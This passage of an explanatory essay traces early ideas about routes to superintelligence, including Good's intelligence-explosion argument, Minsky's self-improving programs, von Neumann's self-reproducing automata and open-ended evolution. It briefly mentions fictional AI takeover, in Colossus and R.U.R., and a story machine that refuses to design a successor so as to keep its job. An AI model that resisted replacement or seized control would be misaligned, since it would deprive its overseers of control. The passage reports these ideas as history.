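# Early routes to superintelligence other than recursive self-improvement

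## Superintelligence, routes to it, and the argument from self-improvement

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave nearly this definition in 2014, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeated it in a survey of experts. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at chess. People have speculated about greater-than-human intellects since the 1860s, first in satire and fiction, and then, from the late 1940s, in papers by mathematicians, psychiatrists and engineers. They disagreed about where such an intellect would come from. Some expected machines to reproduce and evolve, while others wanted to teach a machine as one teaches a child, copy a brain, or breed cleverer people. The best-known proposal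 today is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI design and each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

A route to superintelligence is any proposed process for getting there from existing minds and machines. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list four routes for present-day AI: larger systems of the current kind, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They add that several of these could run at once.

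Authors differ on how far a superintelligence must surpass people. The British statistician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with organisations instead. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish perhaps ten times sooner. A machine could meet Good's definition and fall well short of this one. The kind of superiority also matters. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, while a quality superintelligence thinks better at any speed. A physicist who thought a thousand times faster than normal would reach results before every colleague but might never have an idea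 that was beyond them.

Recursive self-improvement covers more than a program rewriting its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where people still do almost all the work, and where the gains soon die away. Plain "self-improvement" is used even more loosely, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found researchers applying it to a model that merely revises its own answer. The process is recursive when an improvement makes further improvement easier, a distinction that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI that invents a better training method, and so produces a successor that invents an even better one, is improving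 recursively, whereas a draughts program that learns to play better has improved only at draughts.

### The first superhuman mind, and the ones after it

Early writers often conflated how the first mind beyond the human level would arise with how minds would keep improving after that.

Good's argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine already in place and concerns only what happens afterwards. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected people to build that first machine as a very large artificial neural network and train it by reward and punishment, rather like a child. Only later machines would have ultraintelligent designers. The scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain.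 Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the division explicit by defining three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but the earlier steps need separate support. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise treat the intelligence explosion as something that follows human-level AI. An objection to one part of the argument can therefore leave the other intact. Machines might surpass us by evolving and then stop improving, or self-design might work in principle but nobody manages to build a machine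 that can do it.

### Good's argument

The 1965 argument comes down to four lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

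The first three lines are a definition, a plain fact and a deduction. The fourth needs a premise that Good did not supply, because a machine that designs better machines than people can might not be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers adds the condition that people designed the first such machine. It is then no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than that best machine, and therefore better than itself. The condition does not hold for routes such as machine evolution or a breeding programme, where no person designs the first superhuman mind. On those routes, the mind's superiority over human designers would not show that it could design a mind better than itself.

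In 1951, fourteen years before he put the argument in this form, Good wrote in a review of a book on calculating machines that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it could do its own programming. He described a threshold but did not suggest that the machine would then improve itself repeatedly.

The loop appears in Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Once people had a good enough machine, which might cost $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He also guessed that an artificial brain would be of little use until it came near a "critical size". (A decade earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had described a critical size above which machines that build machines become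 "explosive".) The world would then go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. For this reason Good favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

By the time of Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), people must educate the machine and explain to it how it is built before it can start designing a successor. The successor should be bigger and also much cheaper for what it does. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has happened before in any science. This is a claim about the pace of discovery, which a historian could in principle check. Good's 1965 version instead describes an explosion of intelligence itself, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

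The requirement for starting the loop also rose between 1959 and 1965, from a machine good enough to do design work to one that surpasses everyone at everything. The 1965 machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, but the argument uses none of its other abilities. A machine that was bad at poetry and politics could still start the loop if it designed machines better than people do. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin before any machine was ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

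Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before this condition, and Good also leaves it out of his own conclusions.

### What the argument takes for granted

Ord observes that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text: the first AI makes a second, the second makes a third, and so on. The series can go far only if design keeps producing gains. J. Storrs Hall points out that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can then build its own equal, but this does not imply that either of them can improve without limit.

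Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises a more empirical doubt. He argues that research gets harder because the easy discoveries are made first, and computer chips are among his examples. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry doubled the capacity of its hardware about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so it could maintain that pace only by enormously increasing staff and spending. AI software has a better record. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, and they cite a newer estimate of sixfold. The number of researchers and the funding also grew greatly during that time, so these gains do not refute Thorstad. But neither record includes research effort that grows because the research succeeded, which Good's argument depends on. If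 each generation of machines adds more and better researchers, falling productivity need not stop further improvement. Whether each generation would add enough of them depends on quantities that Good did not provide.

He allowed that machines might have a ceiling. In that case, he wrote in 1962, people might have to settle for machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for tasks such as information retrieval. But he thought it more likely than not that no ceiling exists.

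The machine must also be willing to design a successor and have the means to do so. Chalmers calls the obstacles to this "defeaters". They can be motivational, where the machine or its owners do not want to go on, or situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Good discussed only willingness. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. In 1962 he proposed letting a selfish machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he wrote that it could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

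Good's remedy works for a machine that fears being made redundant. It works less well for one that wants to stay as it is, since changing beyond recognition is much like being replaced slowly. The remedy also substitutes a different process, because extra equipment makes a machine bigger but not necessarily a better designer. Someone also has to provide the equipment. The 1962 essay gives a rough guess of about $500 million for the whole project, give or take a factor of ten, and predicts that the machine would make its successor cheaper.

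### Minsky's version and the universal machine

In September 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, published a version of the self-improvement argument with a different starting point. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it can improve itself substantially. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He predicted that once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes more of the text, in which Minsky admitted that it was hard to say how close this threshold was, but wrote that "once it is crossed the world will not be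 the same".

Minsky's program could start well below the human level and improve itself past it, so a single process would produce both the first superhuman mind and the later ones. However, the program must be able to handle something as complicated as itself. Minsky also required it to recognise improvements, and that requirement still applies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of methods from self-correction to automated research, finds that every category it covers depends on a reliable signal of improvement, such as a proof checker, the result of running the code, or a score from another model.

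A machine can work on its own design if that design is written as a string of symbols. The British mathematician Alan Turing had supplied the essential idea in the 1930s with the universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given its description. For example, a simple machine that swaps 0s and 1s along a paper tape needs only three rules: on reading 0, write 1 and move right; on reading 1, write 0 and move right; on reading a blank, stop. If those rules are written in code on the universal machine's tape, followed by the digits 0110, the universal machine reads each digit and applies the matching rule until the tape shows 1001. If the three rules are replaced with rules for addition, the same hardware adds. A machine can store, copy, run and alter a design written this way, including its own program.

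An ordinary computer with enough memory is universal in Turing's sense, so a better program needs no new machinery. Genewein and colleagues note that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer and copy itself without loss. But universality doesn't guarantee speed, and it doesn't show which program to write. Hall therefore distinguishes it from what he calls learning universality, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Whether human intelligence is universal in Hall's sense is an open question.

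### Who wrote, and who gave dates

The earliest accounts came from literary writers. The English writer Samuel Butler, later a novelist, warned in 1863 that machines would "in the course of ages" hold supremacy over the world. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow in intelligence and destroy humanity. Chalmers identifies "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story by the science fiction writer John Campbell, as a forerunner of Good's sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

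Scientists took up the subject after the Second World War, and Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) gathers many of their statements. Von Neumann lectured on machines that build machines in 1948 and 1949. In 1950 Turing proposed educating a simple "child machine", and in 1951 he predicted that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described devices that amplify selection in 1956, and the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers in 1960. Good and Minsky wrote their main statements in the 1960s. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a superpower's computer improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote on the subject in 1985, the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, and the mathematician and novelist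 Vernor Vinge in 1993.

Vinge distinguished superintelligence from fast progress in general. Stanislaw Ulam reported that his friend von Neumann had talked of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history. In his 1993 essay, reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge interprets this as ordinary progress that keeps accelerating, and insists that the essential thing is a superhuman intellect.

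Good was the most persistent forecaster in the group. The table draws on the forecasts that Muehlhauser (2016) collected for the funder Open Philanthropy, and on Chalmers for Vinge's dates.

| Year | Author | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | In 13 to 30 years, so about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
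| 1962 | Good | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | Within the twentieth century |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI substantially solved | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |

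Good's dates all passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Minsky died in 2016. The period Vinge predicted has not yet ended. The missed dates suggest that these authors underestimated how hard the work would be, but they don't weaken the reasoning about what a superhuman designer could do. Good did not treat the date as the main point. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he asked for an association to deal with the dangers.

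Some of the most quoted forecasts of the period should be read with care. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found other clear errors in the article. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, so his forecast hardly describes superintelligence. Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

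### Questions to ask of every route

The routes differ so much in their materials that a common set of questions helps in comparing them:

- What does the process improve?
- What does the improving?
- Where does the gain come from?
- What limits the rate?
- Does the result speed up the process?

In Good's loop, machines design better machines, and the gain comes from each designer being better than the one before. The rate of improvement is harder to determine. Ord focuses on the "generation time", the time that one trip around the loop takes. Suppose that each trip doubles a machine's speed. If every trip takes two years, the machine is 32 times as fast after ten years, which is dramatic, but its speed never becomes infinite. If instead each doubling halves the length of the next trip, the trips take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years.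 Chalmers repeats this calculation from Yudkowsky and adds that physics would cut the series off somewhere. Steps that a faster designer cannot speed up, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment to finish, lengthen the trips well before physical limits matter.

A series of improvements forms a loop only if the results speed up the process that produces them. Breeders have produced faster racehorses for centuries, but this is not a loop, because faster horses have not made them better at breeding.

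## Machines that can build machines more complex than themselves

Horses produce other horses, but manufacturing machines mostly make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it makes screws. In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked whether this was a law about machines or just a feature of the ones people had built so far. If it were a law, a series of machines, each building the next, could never increase in complexity.

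Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods complicated organisms have descended from simple ones. These facts contradict a plausible argument that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. Von Neumann gave the argument in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, his lecture to the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as equipment that interprets the description and does the work. By this reasoning, A should be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

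In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) considered one way that something simple might produce something more complex. A gene probably doesn't contain a full description of a person, but it acts inside another human being, so a few cues may be enough. But this can't explain evolution, which began with simple things in lifeless surroundings. The passage comes from lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The logician Arthur Burks reconstructed them from a bad typescript after von Neumann's death in 1957, so the wording is not always von Neumann's own.

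Von Neumann used the word "complication" for the quantity that seems to decrease from one machine to the next, and he admitted that the idea was "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He meant how complex an object's operations are, not how complex the object itself is. By that standard, a heap of a million girders has almost no complication. Yet when he needed a measure, he counted elementary parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. This matters for superintelligence because intelligence is an ability, which a count of parts does not measure. Von Neumann defended the vagueness by pointing to physics, where people had to study simple systems for a long time before they could form correct concepts of energy and entropy. He thought complication also needed some worked examples before anyone could define it.

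### The constructor, the copier and the tape

Von Neumann's example was a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, catches the ones it needs and joins them together. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from notes and memories of talks von Neumann gave to friends in June 1948. Four handle signals. One passes on a pulse if either of two inputs arrives, one only if both arrive, and one only if the first arrives without the second. The fourth produces its own pulses. The other kinds are a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to zero length when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. To join two girders, muscles contract and pull the girders' ends to the welding organ, which fuses them.

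The choice of parts affects how much the example can explain. There would be nothing left to explain if the parts were as elaborate as whole organisms, and the problem would turn into chemistry if they were as small as atoms. Von Neumann chose parts of intermediate complexity. He conceded that he had thrown out half the problem, possibly the more important half, by not asking what the parts are made of. He also put off the question of fuel. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-reproducing machines, adds that his design cannot repair itself.

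He proposed to make three machines from these parts. Machine A is a universal constructor, which can build any machine X from a coded description of X. The description, written φ(X), is a chain of girders with a side-piece at some joints but not others, so it works like a punched tape of 1s and 0s. A is the physical counterpart of Turing's universal machine, which imitates any computing machine whose description it receives. A uses up the tape as it builds. Machine B takes in any φ(X) and puts out two copies of it. Machine C is a controller that switches A and B on at the right times, ties their products together and cuts them loose.

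So far nothing has broken the supposed law. A can build X only if it has φ(X), which is as complex as X on any reasonable view, and two copies of a tape are no more advanced than one. The decisive step is to let X be the assembly A + B + C itself. The cycle then starts with the three machines and a tape that describes them:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

C makes B copy the tape:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

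C then makes A build a new assembly, which uses up one tape:

(A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

Finally, C ties the new assembly to the remaining tape and releases the pair. The offspring is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which is what the cycle started with. The parent now has no tape and can't reproduce again. Burks notes that if B makes three copies, the parent can keep one, and both machines can then reproduce.

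Von Neumann specified all three machines to work for any X, and only afterwards chose an X that includes them. The design is therefore not circular, even though C takes part in building a copy of C. None of the three can reproduce alone, because A only builds, B only copies tapes, and C only triggers the other two.

### Offspring that differ from their parents

The same procedure can produce a machine with more parts than its parent. Let the tape describe a further machine D as well:

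(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D)

One cycle later the offspring is

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has everything its parent had, plus D. D can be any machine, such as a calculator. Genes reproduce themselves and also stimulate the production of enzymes, and von Neumann compared D to those enzymes. So the law is false, at least if complication means the number of parts. However, the description of D was on the parent's tape from the start, and something had to put it there.

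Accidents can change what is on the tape. Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. Suppose that D contains an organ that fires when either of two inputs arrives, and that an accident to the tape changes the code for this organ into the code for one that needs both inputs. If D′ is the machine that the altered tape describes, the parent is now

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

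The parent itself still has the old D. But B copies the altered tape as it would copy any other, A builds what the tape describes, and C releases

(A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

From then on every descendant has D′, unless another accident intervenes.

The effect of an accident depends on where it happens. Damage to D affects only one individual, because A builds from the tape, not from D. Damage to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the accident alters the tape's description of A, B or C, the machine produces sterile offspring. Von Neumann was pleased that most random mutations in his scheme would be lethal, as in nature, while some would be harmless and heritable.

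A change can be inherited without making the machine larger. In the example, D′ has exactly as many parts as D and may well be useless. Accidents would produce a larger machine only if they lengthened the working part of the description, for instance by copying a stretch of it twice.

### Why the machine must both read and copy the tape

If the machine only read the tape as instructions, its offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce. Putting a description of the tape on the tape doesn't help, because that description would also need describing, and so on without end. B avoids this regress by copying the tape without decoding it, so the tape has to describe only the machines. B also copies anything else on the tape, including mutations. If the machine only copied the tape, it would produce more tapes but no new machines.

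Von Neumann later calculated the minimum length of a machine's description. In a manuscript that he began in the autumn of 1952, he replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. For a machine that fits in a rectangle of α by β squares, the description needs a number for each square, six more numbers for position and size, and punctuation between the numbers, so it takes up at least 2αβ + 12 squares. A machine 100 squares wide and 100 high would need a tape of at least 20,012 squares, about twice its own area. The machine therefore cannot contain this description of itself, but the tape can be attached to it.

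In 1949 von Neumann gave a practical reason against having a machine copy itself directly, without a tape. The parts of a machine connect in every direction, so a copier easily loses track of what it has already done, whereas a tape is a chain with a beginning and an end. The manuscript gives a deeper reason, which is that the copier must probe each part to identify it, and a working machine, unlike a tape, reacts to probing and so changes during the inspection. Von Neumann also suspected that direct copying would lead to logical paradoxes.

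Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, nevertheless consider self-inspection workable. They suggest a machine that scans itself layer by layer and prints a copy as it goes. So von Neumann's design needs both uses of the tape, but perhaps not every self-reproducing machine does.

Living cells use DNA as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. They copy it for the next generation, and separately decode it to make proteins. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that von Neumann proposed his scheme after the 1944 experiment that identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, but before Watson and Crick published its structure in 1953.

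### The threshold

Von Neumann concluded that the apparent law that machines can build only simpler machines holds just for small ones. He conjectured that there is a complexity threshold, a critical size above which machines can build others that are as complex as themselves or more complex. In 1949 he guessed that for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the threshold is "in the millions" of parts, but he added that he had no good estimate.

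The construction supports only half of this claim, that a sufficiently elaborate machine can produce its equal or something larger. It doesn't show that no smaller machine can do so, or that size is what matters. Adding a million girders to a lathe won't make it reproduce. Rocha reads the threshold as a requirement about organisation: a machine needs a stored description, a constructor that can decode it and a copier that can duplicate it. On that reading, the number of parts matters only because the machine has to contain all three, and the number needed depends on how capable each part is.

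According to von Neumann, the building of machines by machines can become "explosive" above the critical size if people arrange it properly. He meant that each machine produces others more complex and capable than itself, however slowly. A line of machines that became slightly more capable once a century would be explosive in his sense, whereas speed is the main feature of Good's intelligence explosion.

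A machine at the threshold would also be far simpler than a human brain, by von Neumann's own figures. He put the brain at about ten billion neurons, and the ENIAC, the largest computer of the time, at about 20,000 vacuum tubes. A machine of a few million parts that could only just reproduce would have thousands of times fewer parts than the brain has neurons. Crossing the threshold would allow machines to progress towards human intelligence, but nearly all of that progress would still lie ahead.

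### What von Neumann proved

Von Neumann left the grid design unfinished, and Burks completed it. *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate that the machine and its tape would occupy about 200,000 squares. This was far more than the computers of the time could simulate, and the first implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. The estimate can't be used to check the guess of millions of parts, because a square that can be in 29 states is a different sort of part from a girder or a muscle.

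Reproduction alone is easy, though for a long time most readers took the result to be a machine that reproduces itself. Crystals reproduce, and Sayama and Nehaniv describe grids in which any pattern produces copies of itself because each square repeatedly adds up the states of its neighbours. The grid's rule causes this copying without any contribution from the pattern.

Burks wanted to exclude such cases, so he proposed that a self-reproducing machine should also be able to carry out any computation. In 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman showed that a trivial reproducer can meet this requirement too. Christopher Langton, who later founded the field of artificial life, dropped the requirement in 1984. He asked only that a machine carry out its instructions to build the offspring and also copy them into it without interpreting them. His example was a loop of about 150 squares on a grid,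 with the instructions circulating inside it. The instructions make the loop grow an arm, which turns three corners and closes into a second loop.

Von Neumann's machine was more than a thousand times larger than self-reproduction alone required. Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in 2000 that von Neumann's main problem was how complexity can grow, and that the universal constructor solves it. The same A, B and C can build any D, so a small change to the tape can produce a different machine that still reproduces. A series of such changes could lead from simple machines to very complex ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson had made a similar point in 1979 when he said that evolution can produce a more complex organism by modifying and extending the instructions, without redesigning the cell's basic machinery. Langton's loop can't become more complex this way. Sayama and Nehaniv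 say that it replicates but does not reproduce, because it has no viable heritable variation.

The texts support McMullin. Both sets of lectures start from the puzzle that organisms have become more complicated, and von Neumann says that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo heritable mutations, in order to rule out crystals. But he did not fully solve the problem that McMullin attributes to him. The manuscript lists five questions for a theory of automata, and the last is whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler and less efficient types to more complicated and more efficient ones. Von Neumann expected definite positive answers to the questions about construction and reproduction. He offered only a few remarks on evolution, partly because nobody had said clearly what "efficient" means. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) revisits the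 same five questions with a simplified model and adds little to his answer on evolution.

### Would the machines become intelligent?

Even if someone built von Neumann's machine, there would be no particular reason to expect its descendants to become more complex. His grid follows its rule exactly, so nothing ever damages a tape. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that his example therefore has no source of variation, so evolution cannot start. They say Darwinian evolution needs traits that pass to offspring, offspring that can differ from their parents, differences in reproductive success, limited lifetimes, and limited space and resources. Von Neumann's scheme allows for the first two.

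*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) makes the related objection that von Neumann described a system that could become more complex but didn't ask what would drive it to do so, and didn't consider interactions between machines as a possible cause. The last point is a little unfair, because von Neumann does mention in the manuscript that conflicts between independent organisms are believed to drive natural selection, and that his models lead to such conflicts. But he goes no further than to say that the conditions may be complicated and deserve study.

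Selection could even work against complexity. Suppose that a machine without D needs ten days to reproduce, that building D adds one day, and that parents and offspring all keep reproducing. After 110 days, one machine without D has become 2,048, while one with D has become 1,024. To spread, D has to make up for the extra day, for example by finding parts faster or preventing damage. A D that proves theorems would normally do neither, so it would spread only where proving theorems helps a machine to reproduce.

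Some of the first experiments in computer evolution support this. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli began using the computer of von Neumann's group in Princeton to study numbers that copy themselves along a row of squares. In his earliest trials, done by hand on graph paper, the numbers could reproduce and mutate, but he saw that they would never become anything more complex than plain numbers. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of cooperating numbers appeared, and later parasites. In 1959 and 1960 he had groups that competed for the same place decide the contest by playing a simple board game, and he interpreted part of each group as its strategy. *From Idea to Reality* reports that skill at the game improved in several runs, though not consistently, and that in one run a parasite disrupted further progress.

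Barricelli's groups improved at a game because he made their survival depend on it. An evolving population of machines might become intelligent in the same way, if people or circumstances rewarded intelligence at every stage. But the rewards would then explain much of that intelligence, and von Neumann's theory does not cover rewards.

### McCulloch's machines that learn

Von Neumann's mutations are accidents, with no tendency to be useful. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had taken part in the discussion after the Hixon lecture, suggested a better source of change. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch, 1952) begins with machines that learn chess without knowing the rules. Their circuits make them look for opponents and try to win, and an opponent stops playing when a machine makes an illegal move. Failure disrupts the machine's internal state, but success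 does not. Its first moves are almost random, but it gradually learns to play legally and then well. McCulloch reported an estimate that this would take about 10 trillion bits of memory, but otherwise no more circuitry than some computers already had.

McCulloch then turned to von Neumann's proposal. A self-reproducing machine built around a universal computer can learn, so McCulloch thought it could build machines that suited the surroundings better than it did, or that changed when the surroundings did. This goes beyond anything in the Hixon lecture, because the parent's experience improves the offspring.

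This idea lacks an important step in Good's intelligence explosion. The offspring of McCulloch's machines are better adapted to their surroundings, but he does not claim that they are also better at making the next generation. A machine could pass on great skill at chess without any of its descendants becoming a better designer. He also doesn't explain how a lesson gets from the machine to the tape. In von Neumann's scheme, offspring don't inherit changes to a machine's body, so some device would have to write the lesson into the description on the tape, in the right code and without damaging the rest. Von Neumann had a similar idea in the manuscript he began that autumn. He saw no difficulty in adding devices that alter a machine's tape in response to what has happened to the machine. He called this a step in the right direction, but said it needed a great deal more analysis.

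McCulloch also passed on a private estimate by David Wheeler and Henry Quastler, who thought that specifying a self-reproducing machine would take about as much information as one large protein molecule can carry. If they were right, such a machine is simple enough to have arisen in nature without a designer. McCulloch suggested that humans arose this way, as robots descended from simpler robots "back to the primordial slime". On this view, human evolution is the best evidence that self-reproduction with heritable change can lead to intelligence. But it is only one case, it took billions of years, and most of the other lineages that started with the same machinery are still bacteria.

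### Open-ended evolution

Researchers in artificial life now study the growth of complexity as open-ended evolution, a term that, like von Neumann's "complication", is hard to define. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in upper limit on diversity or complexity, but notes that there is no full consensus on a definition. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents, explains part of the difficulty. Most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what to measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody foresaw. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough to make a learning problem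 open-ended.

Experiments have advanced further than definitions. In 1999 Hiroki Sayama modified Langton's loop so that loops could collide, break up and produce altered offspring. Sayama and Nehaniv describe these "evoloops" as the first organisms in a cellular grid to undergo true Darwinian evolution, with variation and selection arising from the rules of the grid. The populations evolved towards the smallest loops because small loops reproduce fastest, so this working system also showed the problem of D being a burden.

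Other models do produce growth. In Horiguchi and Sayama's (2026) *Hash Chemistry* models, patterns of occupied squares compete on a grid. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, gives each pattern a score, whatever its size. The higher-scoring pattern copies itself over the other, with some mutations. There are 1,000 kinds of square, so each square added to a pattern multiplies the number of possible versions by 1,000. Some of the larger versions will score higher, so patterns tend to grow.

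How large the patterns grow depends on how they compete. Horiguchi and Sayama tested 60 settings with 30 runs each, varying the distance over which patterns could compete and how often the outcome depended on the particular pair. When every pattern could compete with every other and its score didn't depend on its opponent, one type usually took over the whole grid. When the outcome always depended on the pair, no type dominated and the patterns stayed small. The best overall results came from local competition in which a moderate share of contests depended on the pair. These results partly explain what drives complexity to increase, at least in one artificial world.

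But the growth in these models is in size. On much larger grids, Horiguchi and Sayama found that a population could shift into a state in which ever larger patterns take over. This happens partly because the program chooses competitors by picking occupied squares at random, so a pattern of 50 squares enters contests 50 times as often as a single square does. The hash score also doesn't correspond to any task, so a pattern can keep winning forever without being able to do anything. Von Neumann's part count has a similar weakness.

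*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) also reports a critical threshold, in a simulation of how a society's technology becomes more complex. Past a certain point the growth becomes open-ended, and under some conditions it accelerates until it exceeds the simulation's limit of 10,000 units of complexity. Open-ended growth requires random disturbances that create possibilities for improvement, and enough resources to discover and adopt changes that expand the system. While technology is simple, scarcity can hide the advantages of expanding. Depending on the settings, open-ended growth is common and starts early, or it is rare, starts late and proceeds slowly. This kind of threshold depends on a system's circumstances as well as its size, so it can't be defined by a single number of parts.

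None of these systems contains the kind of population von Neumann described, in which universal constructors compete, mutate and become more complex by natural selection. Sayama and Nehaniv still list creating such a population as an open problem.

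## Self-reproducing machines that evolve past their makers

Samuel Butler predicted superior machines 85 years before von Neumann's Hixon lecture. He thought machines were already evolving, with people reproducing them, so his argument did not need a universal constructor. Later writers imagined machines that would reproduce by themselves at the seashore, in deserts or on the Moon. These proposals rely on copying, evolution and design to different degrees, and it is easy to credit one of these processes with something only another can do.

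### Copying, evolution and self-design

In 1980 a NASA summer study in California examined whether a factory could build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results. The team defined replication as a machine's complete manufacture of a physical copy of itself. They distinguished it from growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass, and from repair, which changes neither the number of machines nor their design.

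In Darwinian evolution, self-reproducing machines would change through heritable variation and selection. The NASA team used "evolution" more loosely, for any increase in the complexity of a machine's structure or function. By their definition, a factory evolves when it adds a better computer to itself, even if it has no other factories to compete with.

In self-design, a machine designs better offspring and then builds them. This can be much faster than selection, which has to wait for useful accidents and discard bad ones. But the machine must already understand itself, like Minsky's self-improving program, so self-design can't explain how machines first became intelligent. Evolution can in principle start from machines with no intelligence.

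*From Idea to Reality* adds the "maker-replicator", which can manufacture other things besides itself. Von Neumann meant his machine to be a maker-replicator that could also evolve. Most engineers who followed him wanted only a maker-replicator, because a factory that copies itself and produces steel is valuable even if its design never changes.

### Butler's argument

Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he published a dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". He developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he attributes it to a writer in an imaginary country. Taken together, the two texts make this argument:

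1. Mind arose on a planet that once had none, so a new kind of mind may arise, as different from the existing kinds as an animal's is from a plant's.
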